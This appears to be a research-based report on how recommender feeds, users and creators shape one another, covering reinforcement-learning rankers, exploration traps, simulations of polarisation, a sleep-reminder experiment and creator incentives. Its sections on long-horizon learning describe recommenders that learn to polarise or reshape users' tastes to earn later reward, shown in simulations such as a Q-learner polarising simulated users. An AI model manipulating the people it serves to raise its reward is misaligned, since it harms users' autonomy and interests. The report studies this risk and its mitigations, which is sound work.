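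Researchers in 2026 have worked on both next-item and long-term rewards. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, made reinforcement learning more stable, but they still trained the recommender to choose the next item, with rewards from a fixed reward model. Matveev and colleagues argue that deployments such as OneRec align a recommender with its reward model and don't optimise long-term reward. They instead trained a music recommender to maximise likes and listening over a whole session. It outperformed two next-item methods in estimates from logged data, but they didn't test it on live users.

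YouTube and Kuaishou have both run reinforcement learning systems for recommendation at enormous scale. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) calls such systems largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. "Experimental" is wrong for those two platforms, but the description may well fit the rest of the industry, especially if it refers to systems that plan across visits. Of the deployed systems described here, only RLUR clearly plans across visits.

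### What is known about TikTok and Facebook

TikTok's leaked 2021 document gives a weighted sum and the aim of retaining users, but it doesn't show how TikTok chose the weights. TikTok could have pursued that aim by setting the weights by hand, tuning them with a search method, or using a policy like RLUR's to adjust them for each user.

A more recent paper from ByteDance, *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presents a model for Douyin, the company's Chinese counterpart to TikTok, that takes in histories of up to 10,000 past actions. A model that uses a long history does not necessarily have a long horizon, because it can use years of past viewing to predict whether someone will finish the next video without considering anything after that video.

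*AutoLike* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to audit TikTok's For You feed from outside. The auditors' program watches videos, decides whether to like them, and learns which actions steer the feed towards a chosen topic. Its success wouldn't show that TikTok itself uses reinforcement learning.

The Facebook documents from 2018 to 2021 describe points that staff chose and changed by hand. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that Facebook has begun to integrate reinforcement learning into its systems, but their brief remark doesn't establish that a long-horizon policy orders the main feed. This evidence therefore doesn't support claims that TikTok or Facebook has trained a system to reshape its users.

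### Could a feed gain by changing its users?

Any feed might change people's tastes as a side effect. The worry about long-horizon learning is that training will favour recommendations that change users in ways that bring more reward later, even if nobody at the company intended it. Kasirzadeh and Evans credit the computer scientist Stuart Russell with raising this concern.

The argument that reinforcement learning can lead a recommender to shift users' tastes needs four premises. What people see must affect what they later want to see. Some tastes must be easier to serve than others, perhaps because they are stronger or more predictable. The reward must include engagement from after tastes have shifted. Finally, the system must try enough different recommendations, and collect enough data, to discover which ones lead to more engagement later.

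Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user clicks on 30% of the articles in a varied mix but at first only 20% of strongly partisan ones. After two partisan articles, the user's tastes shift and the click rate on partisan articles rises to 50%. Over two articles, the varied mix gets 0.6 expected clicks and the partisan feed gets 0.4. Over three, both get 0.9. Over ten, the varied mix gets 3 and the partisan feed gets 4.4. A one-step learner would choose the varied mix because it gets more clicks at first, while a long-horizon learner would choose the partisan articles if it had enough evidence of the later rise in clicks.

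Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob saw his friends in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics. Interests that the system can't observe therefore affect its rewards, and its recommendations may affect those interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that engineers can't easily break this connection by changing what the system records.

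The researchers then tested the idea on simulated users whose political tastes could shift in response to what they read. The learner used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total future reward from each action in each state. It consistently learned to polarise the users early, so that later recommendations matching their new views would succeed more reliably. An ordinary algorithm can therefore find this strategy when it exists, but the researchers built the shift in tastes into the simulation, so the result doesn't show that the strategy works on real people.

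Krueger and colleagues studied a more general version of the problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender judged on how accurately it predicts clicks could improve by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. It could do the latter by changing existing users or by attracting more predictable ones. The incentive is "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, but a change in the training method can make the learner act on it.

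According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, these experiments used population-based training, in which many versions of a model train side by side and the better performers replace the worse ones. Companies already do something similar. A platform that tests several rankers for three months and keeps the one with the best retention is selecting for long-term results, even if each ranker only predicts the next click. Short-horizon training therefore removes the incentive from the algorithm, but not necessarily from the company's process for choosing algorithms.

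### How likely it is, and what might prevent it

One reason for doubt is that the signal is weak. A single recommendation probably has little effect on anyone's opinions, and the system would have to separate that effect from all the other reasons people open an app. Kuaishou needed several special techniques to learn from return times at all. Learning which posts change a person, and which of those changes bring that person back, should be even harder.

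The horizons in use are also short compared with the time political views usually take to change. YouTube's covered part of a day. RLUR's has no fixed end, but a return 20 sessions away counts for only 36% of its value, and someone who opens the app four times a day reaches that point in five days. RLUR also acts only through eight weights, so it can favour videos that draw comments over videos that people watch for longer, but it can't directly choose a series of political videos to change one person's opinions. These limits make a deliberate-looking campaign of persuasion unlikely. They do less to rule out effects on viewing routines, which might change within days and could be influenced by general adjustments.

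The evidence for the strategy comes from simulations, not deployed feeds. The YouTube and Kuaishou papers report viewing, interactions and visits, but they don't measure whether users' interests changed. Their results could come from a system that serves existing tastes better or from one that changes them.

To test directly whether a longer horizon changes what users choose, researchers could randomly assign them to two versions of a feed that differ only in the discount factor, then show both groups the same unranked selection of posts for a week or two. If the long-horizon group then chose a narrower or more extreme set of posts, the longer horizon would be the cause. The RLUR experiments similarly compared discount factors, but on simulated users and with return time as the outcome.

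Researchers have also proposed ways to prevent the problem during training. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe work by Carroll and colleagues, who changed the learner's objective to discourage it from shifting opinions, and by Farquhar and colleagues, who limited its ability to detect opportunities for manipulation. A penalty could reduce the reward according to how far a policy moves people's tastes. Engineers would need to estimate how those tastes would have changed anyway, since people discover new interests without any manipulation. Penalizing all change would also discourage recommendations that introduce people to hobbies they come to love.

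A one-step learner gets no credit for anything that happens later. That makes it look simpler, but it would also pick option A in the earlier example and lose the viewers who would have come back under option B. With a longer horizon, a feed can benefit from leaving people satisfied, but it can also benefit in the same way from changing them.

### What a quick return measures

Cai and colleagues treat retention as the ultimate goal because, they write, it reflects user satisfaction. In a related pattern on Pinterest, the median time before users returned was about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter sessions. Wang and colleagues say that this comparison is observational. Heavy users may simply have longer sessions and come back sooner.

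Even a proven causal link wouldn't show why people returned. Suppose two users each reopen Kuaishou after three hours, one to finish a cookery series and the other by reflex while waiting for a lift. RLUR records a three-hour gap for both. If their predicted gaps are also the same, it gives both returns the same reward, and training reinforces whatever weights came before them. To treat the two visits differently, the system would need other information, such as whether the users say they were glad they came back.

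## How a feed learns from data it has shaped itself

In the data loop, the first of the three feedback loops described at the start, a feed picks posts using reactions to earlier ones and collects reactions only to the posts it shows. The platform can ask users whether they were glad they came back, but it can't ask what they thought of posts they never saw.

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) defines the feedback loop exactly. In round t, the system makes recommendations Aₜ and records the reactions Rₜ. It chooses Aₜ with a model trained on every earlier pair, (A₁, R₁) to (Aₜ₋₁, Rₜ₋₁). The data from each round therefore depend on the data from all earlier rounds.

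Someone with no gardening videos in their viewing history may dislike gardening, or the feed may never have offered them any. De Pasquale and colleagues call this ambiguity exposure bias, and they also describe a loop that affects whose reactions the system records. In their example, a platform has 1,000 users, 495 in one group and 505 in another. In each round, members of the first group have a 40% chance of getting a recommendation and members of the second a 50% chance. Anyone who gets none leaves, and a newcomer replaces them. Newcomers tend to resemble the people already there, so the first group shrinks to a small minority, and the system collects less and less data on what that group likes.

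### A feed that gets stuck on the wrong topic

Suppose a user likes 50% of posts about topic A and 60% of posts about topic B. The feed shows them one post on each. The user likes the A post but not the B post, which would happen to one in five people with these tastes (0.5 × 0.4).

A single reaction would put the like rate at 100% or 0%, so engineers often begin with a cautious guess. Here they start each topic with one imaginary like and one imaginary non-like:

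estimate = (likes + 1) ÷ (times shown + 2)

The estimates are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If the feed always shows the topic with the higher estimate, it now shows A, and A's estimate moves towards the true value of 0.5. B's estimate stays at 1/3 because the feed collects no more reactions to it. Only an early run of non-likes for A can make the feed show B again, such as four in a row, which would lower A's estimate to 2/7. The chance that A's estimate ever falls below 1/3 is about 15%. In the other 85% of cases, the feed never shows B again, and the user likes about 50 of every 100 posts instead of 60.

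An engineer who compared the predictions with the records would find little wrong, because the feed predicts that the user will like about half of the A posts, and the user does. The error is in the estimate for B, which cannot be tested with the new records.

The usual remedy is exploration, in which the feed sometimes shows posts that don't have the highest estimate, as a bandit algorithm does. If the feed shows B another 50 times and the user likes about 30 of those posts, the estimate for B rises to 31/53, or 0.58, and B overtakes A. Exploration loses likes when the early estimate was right. If the user liked only a third of B posts, those 50 showings would bring about 17 likes, compared with 25 for A.

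### How common is this trap?

Researchers call a system that never explores "greedy". *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) retells a classic example of how such a system fails. Unlike the example above, it uses plain averages without imaginary reactions, so B's estimate would be 0. A's average could never fall to 0 after one like, so the feed would be certain to stay with A.

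People also explore on their own, for instance by searching for something the feed hasn't offered. Banihashem and colleagues studied whether that is enough. In their model, each person makes a few choices in a row after seeing the results of everyone before them. People try unfamiliar options when doing so might improve their own next choice, but they have no reason to keep experimenting for the benefit of later users. In every case the main result covers, the group has some chance of permanently giving up on the better of two options, though this isn't certain.

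In the two-topic example, the feed gets stuck because it learns nothing about B by showing A. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that a greedy learner avoids getting stuck in the long run if learning the true value of any inferior option is enough to reveal that the option is inferior. Suppose the feed knew that the two like rates add up to 110%. Once it learned that A's rate was 50%, it would know that B's was 60% and switch. If it didn't know the total, it couldn't tell from A's rate that B was better.

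Real feeds have more information than this one because they also learn from the reactions of similar users. Slivkins and colleagues found that enough variety among users can replace deliberate exploration if reactions depend linearly on users' characteristics. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports a similar benefit from having many options, because a greedy system soon finds a good one. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) proposes a method that starts out greedy and explores deliberately only if the data suggest that learning has stalled.

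A large platform is therefore unlikely to overlook an interest as common as football. It is probably more likely to keep misjudging a taste that few people share, or a new user it has little data on.

### How retraining can make users more alike

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated a community of 100 users whose tastes never changed. Ten new items appeared in each round, and each user picked one item based on personal taste and the item's position in the list. An item in tenth place needed about six times the appeal of the top item to compete with it.

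The researchers tested four common kinds of recommender against random recommendations and against an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. In one version they trained each system once, after 50 rounds, and ran it for another 50. In the other they retrained it in every round after the tenth, using all the data so far. They then measured how much pairs of similar users overlapped:

overlap = items both users picked ÷ items either user picked

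If two users pick ten items each and have five in common, the overlap is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33.

After a single training, users became slightly more alike than they were under the ideal recommender, but the difference soon faded. With repeated retraining, the difference kept growing, and users got no more value from their picks. Those who got the least value tended to have become the most like their nearest neighbour. Recommending popular items made the whole community most alike, while matching items to users by their attributes had the smallest effect of the four methods.

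The result of this simulation depends on users picking some items because they are near the top, and on the system treating those picks as evidence of taste. Each retraining adds to this error, while exposure itself doesn't increase users' interest in the items.

Engineers can correct for some of this by reweighting the data, much as YouTube did when it trained on other recommenders' choices. In an early test by Chaney and colleagues, reweighting gave users more value and made them less alike. But if the feed had no chance of showing a post to a certain kind of user, there are no reactions to reweight, and only exploration will produce them.

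### What changes if interest grows with exposure

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models users whose tastes change. In its simulation, a user has an interest level for each item. At level 0 the user clicks half the time, at 1 about 73% of the time and at −1 about 27%. In the basic case, the level rises a little when the user clicks on the item and falls by the same amount when the user is shown it but doesn't click.

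When a user's interest in an item is above 0, the user clicks more often than not, so interest tends to rise and make further clicks more likely, while interest below 0 tends to fall. If the feed shows the item for long enough, the user ends up clicking almost every time or almost never, which Jiang and colleagues call degeneracy. They ran the simulation for 5,000 rounds with 100 items, five shown at a time. Under every method except random selection, the feed and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five items.

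The assumption that interest feeds on itself does most of the work, as a simpler version of the model makes clear:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

If b is zero, interest starts at 1 and k is 0.1, interest reaches 2.6 after ten showings and keeps growing. If k is instead −0.1, perhaps because the user gets a little bored each time, interest falls to 0.35 and keeps shrinking towards zero. For any k between −2 and 0, interest stays within bounds however the feed selects posts. Jiang and colleagues didn't estimate k for real people, and it probably varies. For example, a serial drama may leave viewers wanting the next episode, but few people want to hear the same joke ten times.

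If a user's interest in an item grows with each click, even a random feed will slowly push that interest to extremes. Interests became extreme faster when the system's estimates of them were exact and it always showed the top items. They became extreme fastest when it showed the items whose appeal grew most with each click. This strategy, a version of the one Kasirzadeh and Evans worried about, also brought the most clicks in the long run.

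In this model, a little random exploration made the well-informed system push interests to extremes faster, because it found items whose appeal grew more quickly. More exploration slowed the process. A steady supply of new items also slowed it, and could stop it if the system kept trying them, because no item then had to appear too often. If the system always chose the top items, new ones only slowed the process. An "item" can also be a whole category. TikTok constantly gets new videos, but a thousand new videos about one celebrity might count as the same item shown a thousand times.

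### Control-theory models from 2026

Control theory is the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. It studies systems in which each adjustment changes the next measurement, so it suits the feedback between a feed and its users. In one model from De Pasquale and colleagues, a user's opinion is a number from 0 to 1, and each post moves it part of the way towards the post's own position:

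new opinion = (1 − α) × old opinion + α × position of the post

The feed shows posts at position 1 to everyone above 0.5 and posts at position 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, a user who starts at 0.55 reaches 0.84 after ten posts and one who starts at 0.45 drops to 0.16, so the gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.69.

Exposure makes opinions extreme in this model because the feed shows only posts at 0 or 1. If it showed users posts that matched their current opinions exactly, those opinions wouldn't change. If it instead picked one post in five at random from the whole range, the average post for someone on the upper side would be at 0.9, and that person's opinion would hover around 0.9 instead of approaching 1. The random posts would also lower engagement, because the model assumes that people engage with what they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes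 engage with posts that enrage them.

Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, give users firmer convictions. Friends and recommendations pull on each opinion, but an inner belief pulls it back, and without a recommender opinions settle down. The platform then looks for the policy that earns the most engagement after subtracting penalties for extreme opinions, for drift away from where opinions would have settled, and for pushing too hard. For one user and one topic, the best policy keeps opinions stable if

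penalties on extremity and drift > (engagement weight)² ÷ (4 × penalty on pushing)

The engagement weight is squared, so doubling it requires penalties on extremity and drift four times as large to give the same guarantee. If the engagement weight is too large, the policy that scores best may let opinions grow more extreme without limit. In other cases no policy is best, because the platform can always find another that scores slightly higher. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), a longer paper by the same researchers, analyzes five such failures. A follow-up from September, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), restricts the weights to the safe range and designs policies that guide opinions to a steady state.

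In Mariano and Frasca's model, the problem comes from the weight on engagement combined with an assumption that the feed can always find a more extreme post, rather than from interest reinforcing itself. A real feed can only show posts that somebody has made, and the researchers list such limits as a subject for later work.

Neither these models nor the simulations by Chaney's and Jiang's teams were fitted to data from real users. They show what would follow if people behaved in certain ways, but finding out whether people do requires an experiment on a working platform.

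### The sleep reminders that raised late-night use

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports one such experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform has more than 400 million daily users, who spend an average of about 1.8 hours a day on it. It asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

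From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a campaign group and left the rest as a comparison group. When people in the campaign group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a small bonus to the ranking scores of the reminder videos. Each user's bonus ended once one reminder had appeared. The average user gets about 400 videos a day, so the campaign directly changed very little of anyone's feed. The researchers followed 100,000 people from each group, all of whom had used the app on the first day.

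During the campaign, the campaign group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the comparison group, and 2.18% more time overall. Their late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the first week afterwards and 3.6% higher in the eighth. Their total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference became too small to detect.

These averages include many people who never saw a reminder, which was a video of under 30 seconds. About 18% of the campaign group saw one, compared with 2% of the comparison group. If the campaign affected people only through the reminders, its effect on those who saw one because of it must have been about six times the average. Luo and colleagues estimate that effect at 93% more late-night use and 14% more use overall.

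### Unmet demand and the rival explanations

Luo and colleagues think the reminders uncovered unmet demand. The system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities, so it showed them few celebrity videos and collected little data that could correct the estimate, as with topic B in the earlier example. The reminders forced it to explore, and it learned from users' responses and kept recommending related videos after the campaign ended. Everyday data might never have prompted this change, because retraining takes resources and a platform may not revise its policy for every weak signal.

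In their model, the match between feed and user is 1 − (ideal share − actual share)², where each share is the proportion of celebrity-related content. If a user's ideal share is 90% and the feed provides 50%, the match is 0.84. Raising the actual share to 85% improves the match to 0.9975. People watch more when the match is better, so total viewing rises even as other subjects lose space.

Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations in the campaign group than in the comparison group, and anime a 2.5% larger share. Civic news took up a 0.9% smaller share, and books a 2.4% smaller share. Subjects that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most.

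The researchers considered several other explanations. If the reminders had persuaded people to enjoy staying up, or had attracted them as a novelty, the effect should have faded soon after the campaign and stayed close to the reminders. If the cause had been a habit of late-night viewing, people should have repeated their old choices instead of watching a different mix of subjects.

Advertising was harder to rule out, because a friendly message from a film star could make people want more celebrity videos. The researchers separated what the feed recommended from the share of those recommendations that people watched. That share rose for almost every subject, with no clear link to celebrities, whereas advertising should have raised it most for subjects close to celebrity content. The researchers couldn't rule out that the reminders made people fonder of the app in general, but time spent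 on livestreams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't cover, stayed the same.

This evidence supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't settle it, because they inferred what the system had learned from changes in the feed. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, much less than games, which fits the explanation less well. As the researchers expected, the estimated changes were largest among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. People who stay up late may prefer games and anime, in which case the new mix of videos could be partly a result of the extra late-night use rather than its cause.

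The true effect may be larger than the reported one, because the system also trains on pooled data and may have changed the comparison group's recommendations. The reminders may have worked for a few people. Among those who hadn't used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the campaign group, but that difference could easily be chance.

### Correcting an error can defeat the purpose

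If Luo and colleagues are right, the feed underestimated some people's interest in celebrities before the campaign and collected too little data to correct the error. The reminders supplied that data, and the feed became better at choosing videos those people would watch. That improvement would explain why the campaign failed to reduce late-night use.

More exploration would help the user who is missing out on topic B, because that user would like more of the posts in the feed. It wouldn't make a sleep campaign work on a platform whose ranking score rewards viewing time, likes and shares, because the system would use whatever it learned to get more of them. The experiment shows that the platform got the opposite of what it said it wanted. It doesn't show whether the extra viewing left people worse off, since the researchers measured neither sleep nor satisfaction.

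The platform could test this explanation by repeating the campaign with two random groups and excluding one group's reactions to the reminders from the training data. If late-night use stayed high only in the group whose reactions were included, the system's learning would be the likely cause. In future campaigns, the platform could exclude everyone's reactions so that the system doesn't learn from sleep reminders how to keep people awake.

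## How people who post adapt to what the feed rewards

The Chinese video platform boosted its celebrities' sleep reminders in the ranking. Most people who post get no such boost, so they have a reason to work out what ranks well. When they make more of whatever did well, they drive the supply loop, the third feedback loop described at the start.

The mix of posts can also shift without anyone changing the kind of post they make. If quick jokes reach much larger audiences than careful explanations, the people who make explanations may give up, and those who make jokes may post more.

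Posters rarely know how much weight a feed gives each signal, so they act on guesses. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026), a study of how creators handle hostile comments, cites earlier research in which some creators thought feeds favoured provocative material and changed what they made. Some also thought toxic comments helped their posts. Such beliefs would change what people post even if they were mistaken.

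### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official about that year's ranking change, which weighted comments and reshares heavily. His example, according to Hagey and Horwitz, was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

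Political parties had similar complaints. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team thought its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but that "you use what works". Some European parties told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

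Inside Facebook, a data scientist proposed curbing the spread of reshared posts to people who were neither friends nor followers of the original poster, and noted that publishers and political operatives said they now relied more on negativity and sensationalism. In public, the company was more defensive. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team working to limit the damage. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

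The memos are good evidence of what publishers and parties told Facebook, but weaker evidence of what the ranking change did. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, so it had a commercial reason to complain, and a party that runs a negative campaign may prefer to blame an algorithm. The 80% figure is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behaviour. The party's leaflets and television appearances might have become just as negative over the same months. A comparison with the party's posts on a platform that hadn't changed its ranking would have been much more informative.

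Other figures from the period are inconclusive. The security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. That period began before the ranking change, and the clashes themselves would have made people angrier. Breitbart, a hard-right news site, lost 46% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, compared with 12% for ABC News, so the change didn't help every partisan publisher.

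Politicians' tweets provide some evidence that people post more of what gets rewarded. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (Markowitz and Taylor, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which Frimer and colleagues analyzed more than 1.2 million tweets by US politicians. Uncivil tweets got more likes than civil ones, and politicians whose uncivil tweets did well tended to post more of them.

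### Do likes affect when people post?

Political parties and publishers employ people to track engagement. Ordinary users mostly don't, but they may still learn from likes, much as a laboratory rat learns to press a lever faster when each press brings more food. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) tested this on more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest used forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening, where fewer people post for money.

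In the researchers' model, posting again quickly takes effort, while waiting means missing out on likes. A simple version of the trade-off is

cost = C ÷ gap + R × gap

where the gap is the time between posts, C is the effort and R is the average rate of likes. The cost is lowest when the gap is √(C ÷ R), so somebody whose rate of likes quadruples should wait half as long. The full model also revises its estimate of R after every post, according to whether the likes beat expectations.

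This model described about 70% of the Instagram users better than one in which people post at a fixed pace. On Instagram, the gaps between posts were 18% shorter, or about eight hours, when the estimated rate of likes was high than when it was low. On the forums, they were 8% to 18% shorter. To test whether likes were the cause, the researchers had 176 people post memes on a mock site for 25 minutes. Participants waited 10.9% longer between posts when each post got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19.

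In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) studied 2,696 Twitter users and found that likes only partly explained when they posted. People posted again sooner after getting more likes than expected, but a model that combined reward learning with habit, meaning a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace, fitted better than Lindström's. Frequent posters relied more on habit, so the people who supply the most posts may be among those less responsive to likes.

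Both studies examine the timing of posts. If people who post holiday photos do so more often because their friends like the photos, the feed gets more holiday photos even though nobody has changed what they post.

### Do likes teach people to express outrage?

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analysed the content of 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court, and the other half, who were less political, about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. The researchers used a classifier trained on 26,000 labelled tweets to identify moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish.

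When the likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. The estimate controls for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets got. The effect is small, since someone who writes four outraged tweets a day would write about one extra every ten days. It was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

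The researchers also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect likes. When outrage earned more likes, they chose it more and more often. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes for half of the participants, and that half learned to prefer neutral tweets.

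The 12 tweets affected participants' choices before anyone received a like. After seeing a mostly outraged feed, participants favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one on their first choice. A ranked feed could therefore influence posters through both the likes they get and the examples they see. But the experimenters told participants to learn what the network liked, which probably made them pay more attention than usual. The Twitter data also can't rule out other causes, and Brady and colleagues measured only what people wrote, which may differ from how angry they felt.

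Later work on hate speech has had mixed results. Markowitz and Taylor analysed 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with American conservatives, and used a list of slurs to identify hate speech. When a hateful post got more upvotes than its author usually received, the author's next post was slightly less likely to be hateful. Upvotes predicted more hate in posts over the following week, but not over a month or longer. Markowitz and Taylor suggest that people often post again before the votes have come in, which might explain the lack of an immediate increase. They also cite a 2025 study of Gab, a similar network, that found no significant link between likes on hateful posts and the toxicity of later posts.

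These results may conflict less with Brady's than they appear to. Brady and colleagues found that feedback mattered less in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common and users could see for themselves what was acceptable. Many people on Parler and Gab may likewise have had little left to learn from feedback.

An experiment that removed personalisation from users' feeds gives another reason to expect modest effects. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports that each 1% change in the toxic posts users saw corresponded to a 0.69% change in the toxic posts they shared among users who had previously seen the most toxic material, and a 0.08% change among those who had seen the least. The experiment changed what people saw rather than how many people saw their posts, so it doesn't test whether reach works as a reward.

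### A model of clickbait and quality

People who post can attract engagement by making better content or by using tricks, and many do both. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) studies this choice with game theory. In its model, quality and gaming both raise engagement. Quality benefits users, but gaming, such as a misleading headline or a needlessly offensive phrase, annoys them. Gaming also takes creators less effort than quality does.

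Suppose there are two creators, all users have the same tastes, and gaming is free. In one of the paper's examples, with simple numbers,

engagement = quality + gaming

user's benefit = 1 + quality − gaming

The 1 is what a user gets from a post made with no effort. A creator loses 1 for each unit of quality and gains 1 if the post is shown to the user.

The creators choose their quality and gaming at the same time. The platform then shows a user the post with the higher engagement, leaving out any post whose benefit to the user is below zero, because the user would refuse it. Since gaming takes no effort, both creators add it until the user's benefit is zero. At that point gaming equals 1 + quality and engagement equals 1 + 2 × quality, so the post with the higher quality is shown.

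Neither creator can settle on a fixed level of quality, because the other could win by going slightly higher. At equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy, each picks a level at random between 0 and 1. A creator who picks 0.4 wins 40% of the time and spends 0.4, which breaks even, as does every other level. The higher of the two picks averages two thirds.

The table gives the average for the post the user sees under three ranking rules. For engagement ranking, it also includes a case in which a unit of gaming takes half as much effort as a unit of quality.

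| Ranking rule | Quality | Gaming | Engagement | User's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, gaming free | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Engagement, gaming at half cost | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Quality alone | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

When gaming the ranking takes no effort, engagement ranking produces posts as good as those under quality ranking, but users get no benefit from them because creators offset every improvement in quality with more gaming. If the platform chooses posts at random, creators put no effort into them. Immorlica and colleagues prove that users are still better off than under engagement ranking whenever they are all alike and an effortless post is worth something to them. If an effortless post is worth nothing, users get no benefit under either rule.

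Making the ranking harder to game lowers quality, because creators spend effort on tricks instead of on the post. The researchers conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would make gaming easier. In the table, quality is much higher when gaming takes no effort, but users do slightly worse, which is a reason for some caution about that advice.

The results change when users differ in how much gaming they tolerate. With two kinds of user, engagement ranking can serve people better than random choice if the kinds are fairly similar, but worse if they are very different. With many very different kinds, each creator aims at one small group and has little reason to invest in quality. Engagement ranking can then produce less engagement than ranking by quality, so even a company that cares only about engagement might do better with another rule. Ranking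 by quality is hard because platforms can't observe quality directly, although they could ask some users about it.

The model also predicts that gaming and quality will rise together, since a creator who adds more clickbait has to offer something better to keep the user. The researchers tested this on tweets that 1,730 people had rated for anger, using likes as a proxy for quality. Angrier tweets had somewhat more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the ranked feed, where 1 would be a perfect match. But likes are a form of engagement, so if anger itself attracts them, the same correlation would appear even if the angry tweets were no better.

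In the model, users also know how good a post is before they open it, so they never regret their choice. Real clickbait works because people can't tell in advance, so the model may understate the harm.

Other rules for allocating attention can encourage better work. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) considers a feed that shows only posts above a minimum quality. Able creators do just enough to qualify, and less able ones drop out. A feed can also show a good video to some people who won't find it worth their time, so that the larger audience gives its maker a reason to improve it for everyone else.

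### When platforms pay for reach

In the Clickbait vs. Quality model, being shown is worth the same to every creator. On real platforms, part of the reward is money, and the company can change how it pays. In early 2026, X announced in *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* that it had more than doubled the pool of money it shares with creators and now based payments on how often paying subscribers saw a creator's posts in the home timeline. X's ranking strongly influences that number, so posts that rank well also tend to earn more.

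Roytburg (2026) interviewed Robby Lefkowitz for *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters*. Lefkowitz had earned $80,000 from X, typically $3,000 to $10,000 a month. He stood by about 80% of his posts and said the rest were meant to be more provocative and "get the people going". He is unusually successful, so his income is weak evidence of what most people earn from provocation, but it shows that the incentive can be large.

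In April 2026 X cut payments to accounts that post clickbait, but didn't necessarily remove the posts. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* argued that X was punishing behaviour its own programme had helped reward. X replaced the programme in September. According to Ammon News' *X replaces ‘misaligned’ revenue sharing program with Original Content Rewards* (2026), the new programme covers original reporting, analysis, photos, videos and memes, and people who regularly use others' material must add something substantial of their own. Applicants need 500 verified followers and 500,000 home-timeline views from verified users in 90 days.

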